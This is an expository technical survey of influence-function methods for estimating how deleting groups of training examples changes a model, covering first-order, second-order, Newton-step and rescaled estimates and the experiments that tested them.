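Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, measured how much these omissions matter in practice. They trained regularized logistic regressions on five datasets of 1,800 to 55,000 training examples. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the examples, and tried to choose groups whose effects would be hard to approximate. Some groups contained examples that shared a feature value or label, had similar inputs or gradients, or had the largest positive or negative influence on a test example. The rest were chosen at random.

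They then retrained without each group and recorded the prediction on a test point, the loss on that point and the total loss on the deleted examples. The Spearman correlation between the estimates and the retraining results ranged from 0.89 to 0.99 across all comparisons. The estimates were often far off in magnitude and nearly always too small.

The exception was groups whose removal lowers the test loss. The test loss in logistic regression is convex, so the curvature that the first-order estimate ignores adds a positive amount to every removal effect. Increases in the loss are therefore larger than estimated, and decreases can be smaller.

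First-order estimates can rank groups incorrectly when the groups differ in leverage, because the estimates then don't underestimate every effect by the same factor. Koh and colleagues show that when a group consists of copies of one example, a Newton step gives the first-order estimate divided by one minus the group's leverage. On synthetic data, they varied the leverage between groups until a small estimate no longer meant a small effect. In another constructed dataset, some estimates had the wrong sign. The estimates tracked the actual effects much more closely on real datasets, but Koh and colleagues did not determine why.

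Part of the agreement probably comes from group size, since the largest groups were a hundred times bigger than the smallest and larger groups tend to have larger effects. But size can't explain all of it. In another test on MultiNLI, a set of 392,702 sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, the number of examples a worker contributed did not predict that worker's influence. The estimated effects of removing each worker's examples still had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.86 with the effects measured by retraining. All of these models were convex, and Koh and colleagues ask whether the pattern would hold for neural networks.

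### Deriving a second-order formula

Basu, You and Feizi, in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, keep the next term of the series. Like Debruyne and colleagues, they keep the total weight of the data fixed:

$$R_\varepsilon(\theta)=\frac1n\Big[(1+\varepsilon)\sum_{z\in U}L(z,\theta)+\Big(1-\frac{p}{1-p}\,\varepsilon\Big)\sum_{z\notin U}L(z,\theta)\Big].$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a relative change in weight, so removal corresponds to $\varepsilon=-1$ instead of the earlier $-1/n$. Write $R_U$ for the average loss on the group, and $g_U$ and $H_U$ for its gradient and Hessian at the trained parameters. Collecting terms gives a simpler form:

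$$R_\varepsilon=R+\frac{\varepsilon p}{1-p}\,(R_U-R).$$

The gradient of $R_\varepsilon$ is zero at the new minimum. Substituting $\hat\theta+\varepsilon\theta^{(1)}+\varepsilon^2\theta^{(2)}$ for the new parameters and matching powers of $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\theta^{(1)}=-\frac{p}{1-p}\,H^{-1}g_U,$$

$$\theta^{(2)}=\frac{p}{1-p}\,\big(I-H^{-1}H_U\big)\,\theta^{(1)}-\frac12H^{-1}\nabla^3R\big[\theta^{(1)},\theta^{(1)}\big].$$

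These are the coefficients of the series, so $\theta^{(2)}$ is half the second derivative and needs no further factor of one half.

The first coefficient is the usual sum of individual influences, divided by $n(1-p)$. The factor $1/(1-p)$ accounts for the weight that the remaining examples gain when the group is removed. If the group is a quarter of the data, this factor raises the estimate by a third.

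The second coefficient compares the average curvature of the group with that of the whole set. If the two are equal and the loss is quadratic, $\theta^{(2)}$ is zero and the first term is exact. A large random group has nearly the same average curvature as the whole set in any direction that many examples share. The correction matters for groups that differ from the rest of the data, such as a cluster of unusual inputs.

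Basu and colleagues omit the third-derivative term in $\theta^{(2)}$ and the term from the curvature of the test loss. They report that ignoring the third-derivative term is roughly justified for the cross-entropy loss in their experiments. Both omitted terms are of second order in $\varepsilon$, like the term they keep, so their result is only part of the second-order estimate.

### The sign of the correction

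Setting $\varepsilon=-1$ reverses the first term and leaves the second alone:

$$\hat\theta_{-U}-\hat\theta\approx-\theta^{(1)}+\theta^{(2)}.$$

The paper is inconsistent about the sign. Its Theorem 1 defines the second-order influence as $\theta^{(1)}+\theta^{(2)}$, and the proof in the appendix ends with the same sum. That sum is the estimate for $\varepsilon=+1$, which doubles the weight of the group instead of removing it. Equation 17, which Basu and colleagues use to search for influential groups, has the right sign for removal, and so does the copy of it in a later appendix. The first term of Equation 17 contains the factor $1-2p$, which appears only if the two coefficients have opposite signs in the sum.

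The five-point regression shows how much the sign matters. For the point $(2,6)$, $p$ is 0.2, the gradient is −4, and the curvature is 4, compared with an average of 1.6. These values give $\theta^{(1)}=0.625$ and $\theta^{(2)}=-0.234$.

| Estimate of the change in slope | Value |
|---|---|
| First order, $-\theta^{(1)}$ | −0.625 |
| Second order, $-\theta^{(1)}+\theta^{(2)}$ | −0.859 |
| Theorem 1 with its overall sign reversed, $-\theta^{(1)}-\theta^{(2)}$ | −0.391 |
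| Retraining without the point | −1 |

Flipping the sign of the influence from Theorem 1 to estimate a removal effect gives a less accurate result than the first-order estimate. Without the sign flip, the same sum is a reasonable estimate of the effect of doubling the weight, giving +0.391 when the true change is +0.455.

Keeping the total weight fixed helps in this example but can hurt in others. In one-parameter least squares, each term of this series is $(h-p)/(1-p)$ times the last, where $h$ is the leverage of the group. This ratio is always between −1 and 1 when the group contains less than half of the data, but the series can diverge when the group contains more than half. If we delete the four copies of $(1,1)$, then $p=0.8$, $h=0.5$ and the ratio is −1.5. The first-order estimate is 2.5 and the second-order estimate is −1.25, while the true change is +1. The plain series, which leaves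 the other weights unchanged, gives a first-order estimate of 0.5 and a second-order estimate of 0.75.

### Tests on logistic regression and a small network

Basu and colleagues tested the formula with logistic regression, first on a synthetic dataset of 10,000 points with five features and two classes, and then on MNIST. They deleted groups of training examples, retrained the model, and computed the Pearson correlation between estimated and actual influence, mainly for a test point that the model had misclassified. Some groups were random and others contained examples of a single class. Group sizes in the main text range from 1.6% to 60% of the training data.

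For random groups from MNIST, the second-order estimate improved the correlation only slightly when the groups were small, but by more than 40% in almost every case once they contained over 36% of the data. With half the data removed, the improvement was above 55%. For groups from a single class, it was at least 15% at every size. According to the appendix, the single-class groups contained 100 to 3,500 images, or at most about 6% of MNIST. The large group sizes in the main text can therefore apply only to random groups, since no digit makes up much more than a tenth of the set.

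These gains seem hard to reconcile with the first-order correlations of 0.89 and above in the earlier study, which also used logistic regression on MNIST. Differences in design probably explain much of the discrepancy. Koh and colleagues tested groups of up to 25% of the data and computed one correlation across groups of very different sizes. Basu and colleagues computed the correlation separately for each group size. Random groups of equal size have similar effects, so modest errors in the estimates can change their order. The second-order formula is most useful for comparing large groups of similar size. The first-order sum may be good enough for comparing a large group with a small one.

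The neural network results were much weaker. The network had two hidden layers of sigmoid units, which are smooth, so kinks in the loss can't explain this. Basu and colleagues trained it on MNIST, added damping of 0.01 to the Hessian and removed between 10% and 50% of the training data. Both the first-order and second-order estimates were below the actual influence measured by retraining, and neither correlated significantly with it. The second-order estimate was slightly better for both random and same-class groups.

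The second-order correction did not fix the estimates in this network, but the experiment does not identify the cause. If cutting the series after one term were the main source of error, adding the second term should have helped more than it did. This does not rule out that explanation, however, because the formula omits part of the second order, the deletions were large, and damping shrinks estimates at both orders.

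### The curvature of the test loss

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, keep the term that Basu and colleagues drop and drop the one they keep. The change in parameters stays at first order, while the expansion of the output $f$ goes to second order. If $u_i=H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta)$ and $u_U$ is the sum of these vectors over the group, the estimated removal effect is

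$$\frac1n\,\nabla f^\top u_U+\frac1{2n^2}\,u_U^\top\,\nabla^2\!f\;u_U.$$

The second term is a sum of products $u_i^\top\nabla^2\!f\,u_j$, one for each ordered pair of examples. The product is positive when both examples move the parameters in directions that affect the output similarly. In binary logistic regression, two examples with similar inputs have a positive product if their labels match and a negative one if they differ. Near-duplicates with the same label are therefore redundant when added to a training set, while similar inputs with different labels help determine the boundary between the classes.

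Heo and colleagues compared the estimators on six combinations of dataset and model, including logistic regression, small fully connected networks and ResNet-9. They chose groups of similar examples, where summed scores tend to fail, and retrained from scratch without each group. The new term gave the highest Spearman correlation with retraining in all six cases, up to 0.67 higher than the first-order estimate. Adding Basu's term to the first-order estimate gave unstable results, and adding it to the new estimator either made little difference or substantially lowered the correlation.

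The result shows that a second-order term can help in a neural network, but the benefit probably depends heavily on the choice of output, which here was the average loss on held-out data. A well-trained model is often near a minimum of that loss, where the gradient is small and the curvature accounts for most of the change. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the extreme case in which the output is the training loss itself, so its gradient is zero and so is every first-order score. For the loss on one misclassified image, the gradient is usually far from zero, and the second-order term may add less.

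The failure of Basu's term is harder to interpret. Heo and colleagues attribute it to the path of the minimizer, which may not be smooth in $\varepsilon$ when training is non-convex. But their own estimator uses the first derivative of that path, so the same problem can affect it to some degree. Both second-order terms also contain the inverse Hessian twice, so weak curvature can amplify either one. An implementation that follows Theorem 1 literally would also subtract a correction it should add, which could make the term look unstable even in a convex model.

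### Searching for the most influential group

So far we have assumed that the group is given. Often we instead want to find the $k$ training examples that would change a prediction most if deleted together. First-order scores give a quick answer. The estimated effect of a group is the sum of its members' scores, so the group with the largest estimated effect is the $k$ examples with the highest scores.

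Hu and colleagues prove that this ranking can fail even in linear regression. Three things go wrong:

- An example with high leverage can have the largest true effect and still rank below another, because the first-order estimate understates it more.
- A group of similar examples can matter far more than its members do separately. Deleting $c$ copies of an example with leverage $h$ has $c(1-h)/(1-ch)$ times the effect of deleting one copy. For the four copies of $(1,1)$, each with leverage 1/8, the ratio is 7.
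- Two examples can each have a large effect alone but partly cancel together, so that deleting both changes the prediction less than deleting the better one.

Correcting each score for leverage fixes only the first of these.

With the second-order formula, the search becomes a quadratic problem. Basu and colleagues give each training example a weight $w_i$ and solve

$$\max_w\;c_1\,w^\top a+c_2\,w^\top Bw\qquad\text{with at most }k\text{ nonzero weights}.$$

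The vector $a$ contains the individual scores, and the matrix $B$ contains the interactions between pairs. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the size of the group and of the dataset. Trying every group of size $k$ would take far too long, so the method replaces the limit on the number of nonzero weights with a limit on the sum of their absolute values. It then maximizes the objective by gradient ascent, moving the weights back into the allowed region after each step.

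On 20,000 synthetic points, this search found groups of 10% to 30% of the data with higher influence than groups chosen by first-order ranking or at random. However, Basu and colleagues measured influence with the same second-order formula that the search optimizes, so the search should score well. Only retraining without the chosen groups would show whether they actually have more influence.

Hu and colleagues also study an adaptive search that deletes the most influential training example, refits the model, recomputes all the scores and repeats. Since each score reflects the earlier deletions, the search can avoid pairs whose effects cancel. They prove that it finds the best pair in their cancellation example if that pair includes the most influential single training example. It can still miss a cluster of similar examples, because no member scores highly until several others have been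 deleted, and the search never restores an example it has deleted.

In their experiments, the adaptive search found groups with more influence than those found by one-pass ranking at every group size tested. The tests covered linear regression on concrete strength, logistic regression on simulated waveforms and a two-layer network on MNIST. For the network, they averaged over five trained models. Exact adaptive search would have required retraining all five after every deletion, so they used approximations that needed less computation.

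Hu and colleagues suggest second-order influence as a better way to detect clusters, and their version for linear regression has the correct sign for removal, but the search is still difficult. The well-known guarantee that greedy search comes within a factor of $1-1/e$ (about 63%) of the best possible result requires diminishing returns, meaning that an example never adds more to a larger group than to a smaller one. Clusters of similar examples break this condition, and the second-order objective generally does not satisfy it either.

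The interaction term of Heo and colleagues has a clearer benefit for choosing data to add. Adding a group reverses the sign of the first-order term but not of the interaction term, so the estimate rewards useful examples and penalizes overlap between them. Heo and colleagues used the estimate to pick 5% of about 270,000 instruction-tuning examples, one at a time, for Llama-3.1-8B, then fine-tuned the model on the selection for each of seven tasks.

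Picking the examples with the highest first-order scores did worse than random choice on six of the seven tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 19.4, compared with 46.8 for random choice. Adding the interaction term raised the GSM8K score to 52.7, and selection then beat random choice on every task. Two methods based on text similarity scored higher still on GSM8K, at about 58. The experiments measured task performance, so they support using the interaction term to avoid redundant examples, but they are little evidence that it predicts the effect of retraining a model this large.

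### Learning the group score from retrained models

Sun and colleagues avoid the series altogether and learn to score groups from the results of actual training runs. Their method, AirRep, turns each text into a vector of 384 numbers with a small language encoder. The score of an example for a test text is the inner product $s_i$ of their two vectors, and the score of a group is a weighted average,

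$$\sum_{i\in U}\alpha_i s_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{|s_i|}}{\sum_{j\in U}e^{|s_j|}}.$$

The weights are largest for the training examples most closely related to the test text, whether positively or negatively. Sun and colleagues chose these weights because they found that each test example depends on only a few training examples and the rest mostly add noise.

To train the encoder, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, on 10,000 subsets of 1,000 examples each and recorded each resulting model's loss on held-out texts. The encoder then learned to predict which of two subsets gives the lower loss on a given text. Pairs whose losses were too close to separate from noise received little or no weight.

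On four datasets not used in this training, AirRep reached an average LDS of 0.262. The best competitor, a first-order influence method called LoGra that compresses the gradients, reached 0.185 with vectors 48 times as long. AirRep scored 0.461 against LoGra's 0.268 on a dataset of safe and unsafe responses, but the two were almost level on Tulu, a mixed instruction dataset, at 0.151 and 0.149.

Most of the gain came from training the encoder. The untrained encoder scored 0.077, training it with plain averaging raised the score to 0.198, and training it together with the weighted average added the remaining 0.064. Adding the weights to LoGra without training helped only slightly.

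Sun and colleagues relate the weighting to higher-order influence functions. In an appendix, they extend the formula of Basu and colleagues to higher orders and show that each order reweights the examples by how well they align with the rest of the group. They add the terms as in Theorem 1, so the result again describes adding weight to examples instead of removing them. Their third-order term also has the opposite sign from the one the recursion gives. Neither error affects AirRep's scores, because the method does not compute these terms.

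The resemblance is also loose. An interaction in the series depends on how two training examples relate, whereas in AirRep the other members of a group affect an example's weight only through the sum in the denominator. Two near-duplicates therefore get the same group score as two unrelated examples with the same values of $s_i$, although deleting one pair would usually have a different effect from deleting the other. The extra 0.064 shows that a better way of pooling scores improves predictions for random subsets, but it is not evidence that the second-order terms of an influence function would do the same.

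AirRep needs many training runs before it can score any examples, and influence functions were meant to avoid such runs. Once trained, it scores examples about 80 times faster than LoGra. Sun and colleagues also compared it with a version of LoGra that uses shorter vectors, training AirRep on only enough data to match that version's accuracy. With this training included, each method took 5.6 GPU-hours to score about 475,000 examples. They tested AirRep only on fine-tuning, where training thousands of small models is practical.

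## Newton steps and rescaled influence

The second-order formula corrects once for the curvature lost by removing a group. For a quadratic loss, each later term applies the same correction again, and a *Newton step* sums all the terms by solving one linear system.

### One solve instead of a series

Suppose we delete a group $U$ that makes up a share $p$ of the data, and write $g_U$ and $H_U$ for its average gradient and Hessian, as before. The gradients of all the examples sum to zero at the trained parameters, so the loss on the remaining data has gradient $-p\,g_U$ there. Its curvature is $H-pH_U$. A Newton step replaces the remaining loss with the quadratic that has this gradient and curvature, and jumps to the minimum of that quadratic:

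$$\hat\theta_{-U}-\hat\theta\approx(H-pH_U)^{-1}\,p\,g_U.$$

The first-order estimate is $H^{-1}p\,g_U$, which differs from the Newton step only in using the curvature of all the data. When we delete $(2,6)$ from the five-point regression, $p\,g_U$ is −0.8. The first-order estimate divides this by the full curvature of 1.6 and gives −0.5, while the Newton step divides it by the remaining data's curvature of 0.8 and gives the exact answer, −1.

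Expanding the inverse shows where the other terms went:

$$(H-pH_U)^{-1}=H^{-1}+H^{-1}(pH_U)H^{-1}+H^{-1}(pH_U)H^{-1}(pH_U)H^{-1}+\dots$$

The first term gives the first-order estimate, and each later term adds one more power of the leverage. The Newton step doesn't need this series to converge. Adding two more copies of $(2,6)$ made the successive estimates alternate between 1 and 0, but the Newton step for that change is $1.6/3.2=0.5$, which is correct.

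When the loss is not quadratic, the Newton step still treats the curvature as constant over the step. It therefore includes every power of the leverage but no third derivatives, whereas the full second-order formula includes one power of the leverage and the first term involving third derivatives. Neither is always more accurate. In the Poisson example, the true change is −0.470, the Newton step gives −0.375, and the full second-order estimate gives −0.405. A second Newton step, with the gradient and curvature recomputed at the new parameters, brings the total to −0.466, but in a large model it requires another pass over the remaining data and another linear solve.

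In logistic regression, leverage seems to matter more than the change in curvature. Daryl Pregibon noticed by 1981 that one Newton step is very accurate for single deletions. Koh and colleagues found similar accuracy for groups of up to a quarter of the data. On four of their datasets, the Newton step closely matched the results of retraining, though somewhat less so for hospital readmissions among diabetes patients. First-order estimates for the same groups were often far too small. They left out MNIST because it required too much computation.

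### Why first-order estimates shrink in high dimension

For a single example, the Newton step often has a simple form. In a generalized linear model, such as linear or logistic regression, the prediction depends on the input $x$ only through a weighted sum of its features, and the curvature of one example's loss is a number $c$ times the matrix $xx^\top$. This matrix has rank one, and the Sherman–Morrison formula for updating an inverse then gives

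$$\text{Newton step}=\frac{\text{first-order estimate}}{1-h},\qquad h=\frac{c}{n}\,x^\top H^{-1}x.$$

In logistic regression, $c=\hat y(1-\hat y)$, where $\hat y$ is the predicted probability. The example's leverage is $h$, so the first-order estimate is $1-h$ times the Newton step.

The average leverage rises with the ratio of parameters to examples, so the correction matters most when this ratio is high. A typical example then supplies much of the curvature in the direction that deleting it moves the model, and few other examples constrain the parameters in that direction. The first-order formula divides by a curvature that still includes the deleted example's contribution.

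*Newfluence* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) proves that the fraction $1-h$ also applies to the true change in test loss, up to a smaller error. The theorem covers convex generalized linear models with Gaussian features and a regularizer that curves upward everywhere, in the limit where the numbers of parameters and examples grow in proportion.

They also simulated logistic regression with twice as many features as examples. Under weak regularization the leverages averaged about 0.69, so the first-order estimate for a typical example was less than a third of the true effect. The ranking was much more accurate. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, was 0.88 for the first-order estimates (94% of pairs in the right order) and at least 0.99 after the correction. With regularization a thousand times stronger, the average leverage fell to about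 0.05 and both methods ranked the examples perfectly.

Zou and colleagues conclude that influence functions are unreliable in high dimensions. That is fair for the magnitudes of the estimates but a little strong for their rankings, at least on these data. Independent Gaussian features probably give most examples similar leverages, so the first-order estimates shrink by similar factors and mostly keep their order. Leverages can be less uniform in real datasets.

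### Correcting each example separately

Like the second-order estimate, a Newton step needs a fresh calculation for every group and gives no individual scores to add up. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Ittai Rubinstein and Samuel Hopkins propose a compromise. They take the Newton step for each example as if it were the only one deleted, and add the results:

$$\text{rescaled estimate for }U=\sum_{i\in U}\frac{s_i}{1-h_i},$$

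where $s_i$ is the first-order removal effect of example $i$. The procedure for logistic regression is short. Train the model once and factorize its Hessian. For each training example, multiply the inverse Hessian by the feature vector to get the leverage, then divide the example's first-order score by one minus that leverage. The score of any group is the sum over its members.

Each factor $1/(1-h_i)$ depends on the full training set and on example $i$, but not on the other members of the group, so the scores stay additive. The rescaling added negligible running time in all of Rubinstein and Hopkins's experiments. It would add more in a model whose Hessian is too large to factorize, because computing the leverages would then take at least one solve per training example. The same leverages can be reused for every test example.

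The correction accounts for the curvature that deleting an example removes in its own direction, but not for the curvature that deleting the rest of the group removes there. If two identical examples each have leverage 0.25, deleting both removes half of the curvature in their direction. For a quadratic loss, if their first-order effects add up to 1, the true effect is $1/(1-0.5)=2$, while the rescaled estimate is $1/(1-0.25)\approx1.33$. The rescaled estimate would be correct if the examples had the same leverages and first-order effects but shared no curvature.

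Rubinstein and Hopkins prove a bound on the gap between the rescaled estimate and the Newton step for the whole group, assuming that no single example dominates the curvature in any direction and that different examples overlap little. The gap grows at most with the square of the number of deletions $k$, as long as $k$ stays below a limit that shrinks as the overlap grows. For the identical pair, the overlap is 0.25 and the limit is 1.5 deletions, so the theorem does not cover deleting both. Random feature vectors in many dimensions are close to orthogonal, so they satisfy the condition much more easily. For linear regression with Gaussian features, Rubinstein and Hopkins calculate informally that the rescaled estimate is close to the Newton step while $k$ is well below $n/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of parameters, even when $d$ is a sizeable fraction of $n$.

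### Tests on frozen features

The experiments used binary logistic regression with mild regularization on six datasets. The features came from frozen pretrained networks, except for the Enron emails, where they were word counts.

| Dataset | Task | Source of features | Training examples | Features | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50 | natural or artificial sounds | OpenL3 | 1,600 | 512 | 83.0% |
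| CatDog | cats or dogs | ResNet-50 | 9,600 | 2,048 | 80.9% |
| AutoTruck | cars or trucks | ResNet-50 | 9,600 | 2,048 | 92.7% |
| DogFish | dogs or fish | Inception v3 | 1,800 | 2,048 | 98.3% |
| Enron | spam or ordinary email | word counts | 4,137 | 3,294 | 96.1% |
| IMDB | positive or negative reviews | BERT | 40,000 | 512 | 87.7% |

On the first five, Rubinstein and Hopkins removed groups of between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples and refitted the model. Some groups were random, some were clusters of similar examples, and some were drawn from the examples with the largest first-order influence. They compared estimated and actual changes in test predictions, test loss, and loss on the full training set, including the deleted examples.

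The rescaled estimates were close to the actual effects in nearly every case and agreed with the Newton step, while the first-order estimates were usually too small. The rescaled estimates did worst on ESC-50. The results are presented as scatter plots without correlations or average errors, so the improvement is clear but not quantified.

The CatDog results show that first-order estimates can also rank groups in the wrong order. The relationship between the estimate and the true effect depended on how the group was chosen, so a group with a larger estimate could have a smaller effect. Rescaling restored the correct order. It also helps explain why summed first-order scores rank groups so well on most real data, a question Koh and colleagues left open. If most examples have similar leverages, the first-order estimate is roughly a constant fraction of the rescaled one, so it ranks groups well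 but underestimates their effects.

On random subsets of IMDB, the first-order estimates got worse as the number of examples fell towards the number of features, while the rescaled estimates stayed accurate on all but the smallest subsets. On DogFish, the two estimates agreed only under strong regularization, when deleting examples barely changes the curvature.

Rubinstein and Hopkins also tried data poisoning by adding a test image to the AutoTruck training set with the wrong label. First-order influence understated how much this changed the model's prediction on that image, and the rescaled score came much closer. A detector that looks for large scores would have a better chance of catching the image if it used the rescaled score, but they did not report how often such a detector would succeed.

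### How the errors grow

That paper bounds the gap between the rescaled estimate and the Newton step, so the bound is useful only if the Newton step is close to the result of retraining. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2026) examines whether it is.

Earlier proofs required the loss to curve upward by at least some fixed amount over the whole region where the parameters might lie. Logistic regression doesn't meet this condition, because its curvature decays exponentially as the parameters grow and the predictions become confident. Regularization restores a minimum curvature $\lambda$, but the resulting error bounds contain $1/\lambda^3$, and good values of $\lambda$ are small, on the order of $d/n$. For such $\lambda$, with everything else well behaved, the old bounds grow as data are added, although the actual error shrinks.

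The new theorem looks only at the neighborhood of the point where the Newton step lands. It has three conditions:

- The remaining loss curves upward by at least $1/C_{\mathrm{op}}$ in every direction within a radius $r$ of that point.
- The curvature changes little along the step. If $\Delta$ is the step, the change in the Hessian multiplied by $\Delta$ has length at most $C_h$.
- The product $C_hC_{\mathrm{op}}$ is smaller than $r$.

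The remaining loss then has a local minimum within $C_hC_{\mathrm{op}}$ of the landing point. If the curvature were constant, the gradient at the landing point would be zero. The curvature changes only a little, so the gradient there is at most $C_h$. Because the loss curves upward, its outward slope increases by at least $1/C_{\mathrm{op}}$ per unit of distance from the landing point. Beyond a distance of $C_hC_{\mathrm{op}}$ the loss must be rising, so the lowest point in the neighborhood lies within that distance.

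In the Poisson example, a radius of 0.25 satisfies the conditions, and the theorem places the minimum within 0.22 of the Newton step. The actual distance is 0.095.

To see how the errors scale, Rubinstein and Hopkins apply the theorem to logistic regression with Gaussian features, where $k$ and $d$ are both much smaller than $\sqrt n$. The table gives their rates for deleting $k$ random examples, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. The last column divides each rate by the typical size of the parameter change, about $\sqrt{kd}/n$.

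| Estimate | Error in the parameters | Error relative to the change |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | $(k^{1/2}d^{3/2}+k^{3/2}d^{1/2})/n^2$ | $(d+k)/n$ |
| Rescaled | $(kd+k^{3/2}d^{1/2})/n^2$ | $(\sqrt{kd}+k)/n$ |
| Doubly rescaled | $kd/n^2$ | $\sqrt{kd}/n$ |
| Newton step | $kd/n^2$ | $\sqrt{kd}/n$ |

The first-order estimate's relative error comes from omitting two terms, $d/n$, the average leverage of a single example, and $k/n$, the fraction of the data deleted. Rescaling each example's influence removes the $d/n$ error. The $k/n$ error remains because, in a large random deletion, each example has little leverage but the group removes a fraction $k/n$ of the curvature.

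The doubly rescaled estimate, a new method, corrects for this by multiplying the rescaled estimate by $n/(n-k)$. The same factor appears in the first-order term of Basu and colleagues' formula because they keep the total weight of the data fixed. The factor is the same for every group of a given size, so it doesn't change a ranking of equal-sized groups or an LDS computed from subsets of one size.

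The Newton rate bounds the error from below as well as above, so a better analysis could not improve it by much. With 100 times as many parameters as deletions, the first-order error is roughly ten times the Newton error. The two errors are comparable when the number of deletions $k$ is close to the number of parameters $d$.

For the worst possible group of $k$ examples, the Newton error rises to $(k^2+kd)/n^2$, and the rescaled estimate differs from the Newton step by at most the same order. This is consistent with the example of the identical pair, because the worst case is over groups chosen from Gaussian data, which contain no duplicates. When $k$ exceeds $d$, the worst-case rates no longer show an advantage for the Newton step over the first-order estimate.

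Rubinstein and Hopkins checked the random case on simulated data with 65,536 examples and 512 features, and on IMDB reviews with frozen BERT features. In both, the Newton step and the doubly rescaled estimate were substantially more accurate than the other two estimates, especially for large deletions. The simulation was outside the theorem's range, since $\sqrt n$ is only 256. They conjecture that the random-case rates hold until $k$ or $d$ reaches a fixed fraction of $n$.

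Rescaling is most useful when $d$ is close to or above $n$, but the proven rates hold only when $d$ is well below $n$. Zou and colleagues' theorem covers those larger values of $d$, but only for deleting one example.

### Whether this carries over to deep networks

None of these papers tested a deep network whose internal layers were being trained. Rubinstein and Hopkins regard logistic regression with many features as a useful stand-in for other models with many parameters. They also point out that TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, uses a related logistic regression to attribute a network's predictions. Better estimates for logistic regression could improve such methods, provided the related regression responds to deletions as the network does.

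Using the network's own Hessian creates a more basic problem. A Newton step goes to the point where the local quadratic approximation has zero gradient, which is a minimum only if the curvature is positive in every direction. Suppose the training loss has curvature 1 in some direction, with 1.2 from the deleted example and −0.2 from all the others. Deleting the example leaves a curvature of −0.2, so the Newton step is −5 times the first-order estimate. The step moves toward a maximum along that direction, while gradient descent on the remaining data would move the other way. If the curvature is positive in some directions and negative in others, the step goes to a saddle point. Rescaling has the same problem, because the leverage here is 1.2 and the factor $1/(1-1.2)$ is −5.

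The theorem does not help here, because it assumes that the loss curves upward in every direction around the landing point, with no flat directions. Even where this assumption holds in a non-convex loss, the theorem shows only that a local minimum exists nearby. Rubinstein and Hopkins note that a particular training algorithm may not find that minimum.

One remedy is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters. If the loss is convex, no example then contributes negative curvature, and a little damping keeps every leverage below 1. But the size of the correction now depends on the damping. If one example supplies all the curvature $a$ in its direction, a damping of $\mu$ gives it a leverage of $a/(a+\mu)$. The first-order score is then a tenth of the Newton step when $a = 9\mu$, and nine tenths when $\mu = 9a$. In a classifier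 that fits its training data with high confidence, $\hat y(1-\hat y)$ is tiny for most examples, so rescaling might change little at ordinary levels of damping.

The computation is also harder. Rubinstein and Hopkins note that the Sherman–Morrison formula makes rescaling efficient for networks with ReLU units. The formula works well for the Gauss–Newton matrix of a network with one output, but the exact Hessian also has terms that link weights in different layers, and the rank of those terms grows with the number of active units. With many outputs, each example contributes a higher-rank matrix even to the Gauss–Newton version, so correcting the example's score takes several solves instead of one.

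A full Newton step requires a new solve for every group, usually an iterative one that runs over the remaining data many times. This makes it too slow for searching through groups, but practical for checking a few. An LDS test with 100 subsets would take 100 solves per trained model, which should be feasible for a small network, since the test already requires 100 retrainings. If the Newton step agreed with retraining where the first-order sum did not, the missing leverage terms would be the likely cause of the first-order error.

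## The experiments that found influence estimates fragile

For some years, Koh and Liang's network of 2,616 parameters was one of the few deep networks on which anyone had compared influence estimates with the results of retraining. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) made the same comparison on larger networks, ending with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They concluded that first-order estimates are fairly accurate in shallow networks but often wrong in deep ones.

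The experiments all followed much the same procedure. The researchers trained a network, chose a test point, and picked the training examples with the highest estimated influence on it. They deleted these examples one at a time, continued training from the existing parameters after each deletion, and correlated the actual changes in test loss with the estimates.

### A network small enough for the exact Hessian

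The first experiments used Iris, a set of 150 flowers from three species, each described by four measurements. The basic network had one hidden layer of five ReLU units, or 43 parameters counting biases, which was small enough for Basu and colleagues to compute and invert the full Hessian. They trained it for 60,000 steps and chose the test flower with the largest loss. They then tested the top sixth of the training flowers by influence (at most 25), with 7,500 more training steps after each deletion.

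With weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, the Spearman correlation was 0.97. Without it, the correlation was 0.508, and the sizes of the estimated parameter changes were much further from those measured by retraining. The Hessian of the network trained without weight decay was singular, so Basu and colleagues added damping of 0.001 to invert it. They conclude that the omitted terms of the Taylor series are large when there is no weight decay.

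That conclusion doesn't follow from the experiment, because weak curvature could produce the same mismatch. Along a direction with no curvature, damping of 0.001 makes the formula multiply the gradient by 1,000, so the damping alone determines the estimated change. The actual change depends on how far the optimizer gets in 7,500 steps, so there is no reason for it to match the estimate. Higher-order terms apply the same damped inverse more times, so they could easily make the mismatch worse.

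The estimates were also worse for larger networks. The correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as the width rose from 8 to 50 units, and it fell considerably by a depth of eight layers. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian grew with depth, and Basu and colleagues suggest that this greater curvature makes the Taylor approximation less accurate.

The largest eigenvalue is an unlikely cause, though. Giordano and colleagues' error bound depends on the flattest direction, and the largest eigenvalue doesn't measure leverage or how fast the curvature changes. Basu and colleagues also raised the weight decay from 0.03 to 0.075, which lowered the loss curvature and improved the Spearman correlation from 0.47 to 0.72. But weight decay also adds curvature in the flattest directions, so this result fits either explanation.

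The Iris experiments make it less likely that the fragility comes from approximating the inverse-Hessian-vector product. Replacing the exact product with the randomized approximation that large networks require lowered the correlations only slightly, although the drop was larger in deeper networks.

### From a small image classifier to ImageNet

Basu and colleagues next trained a convolutional network like Koh and Liang's on a tenth of MNIST, and largely confirmed the earlier result. With weight decay, the estimates for the 100 most influential training images correlated well with the results of retraining, though the Spearman correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. The correlations dropped sharply for 100 training images around the 30th percentile of influence. Without weight decay, the estimates were poor for every test image they tried.

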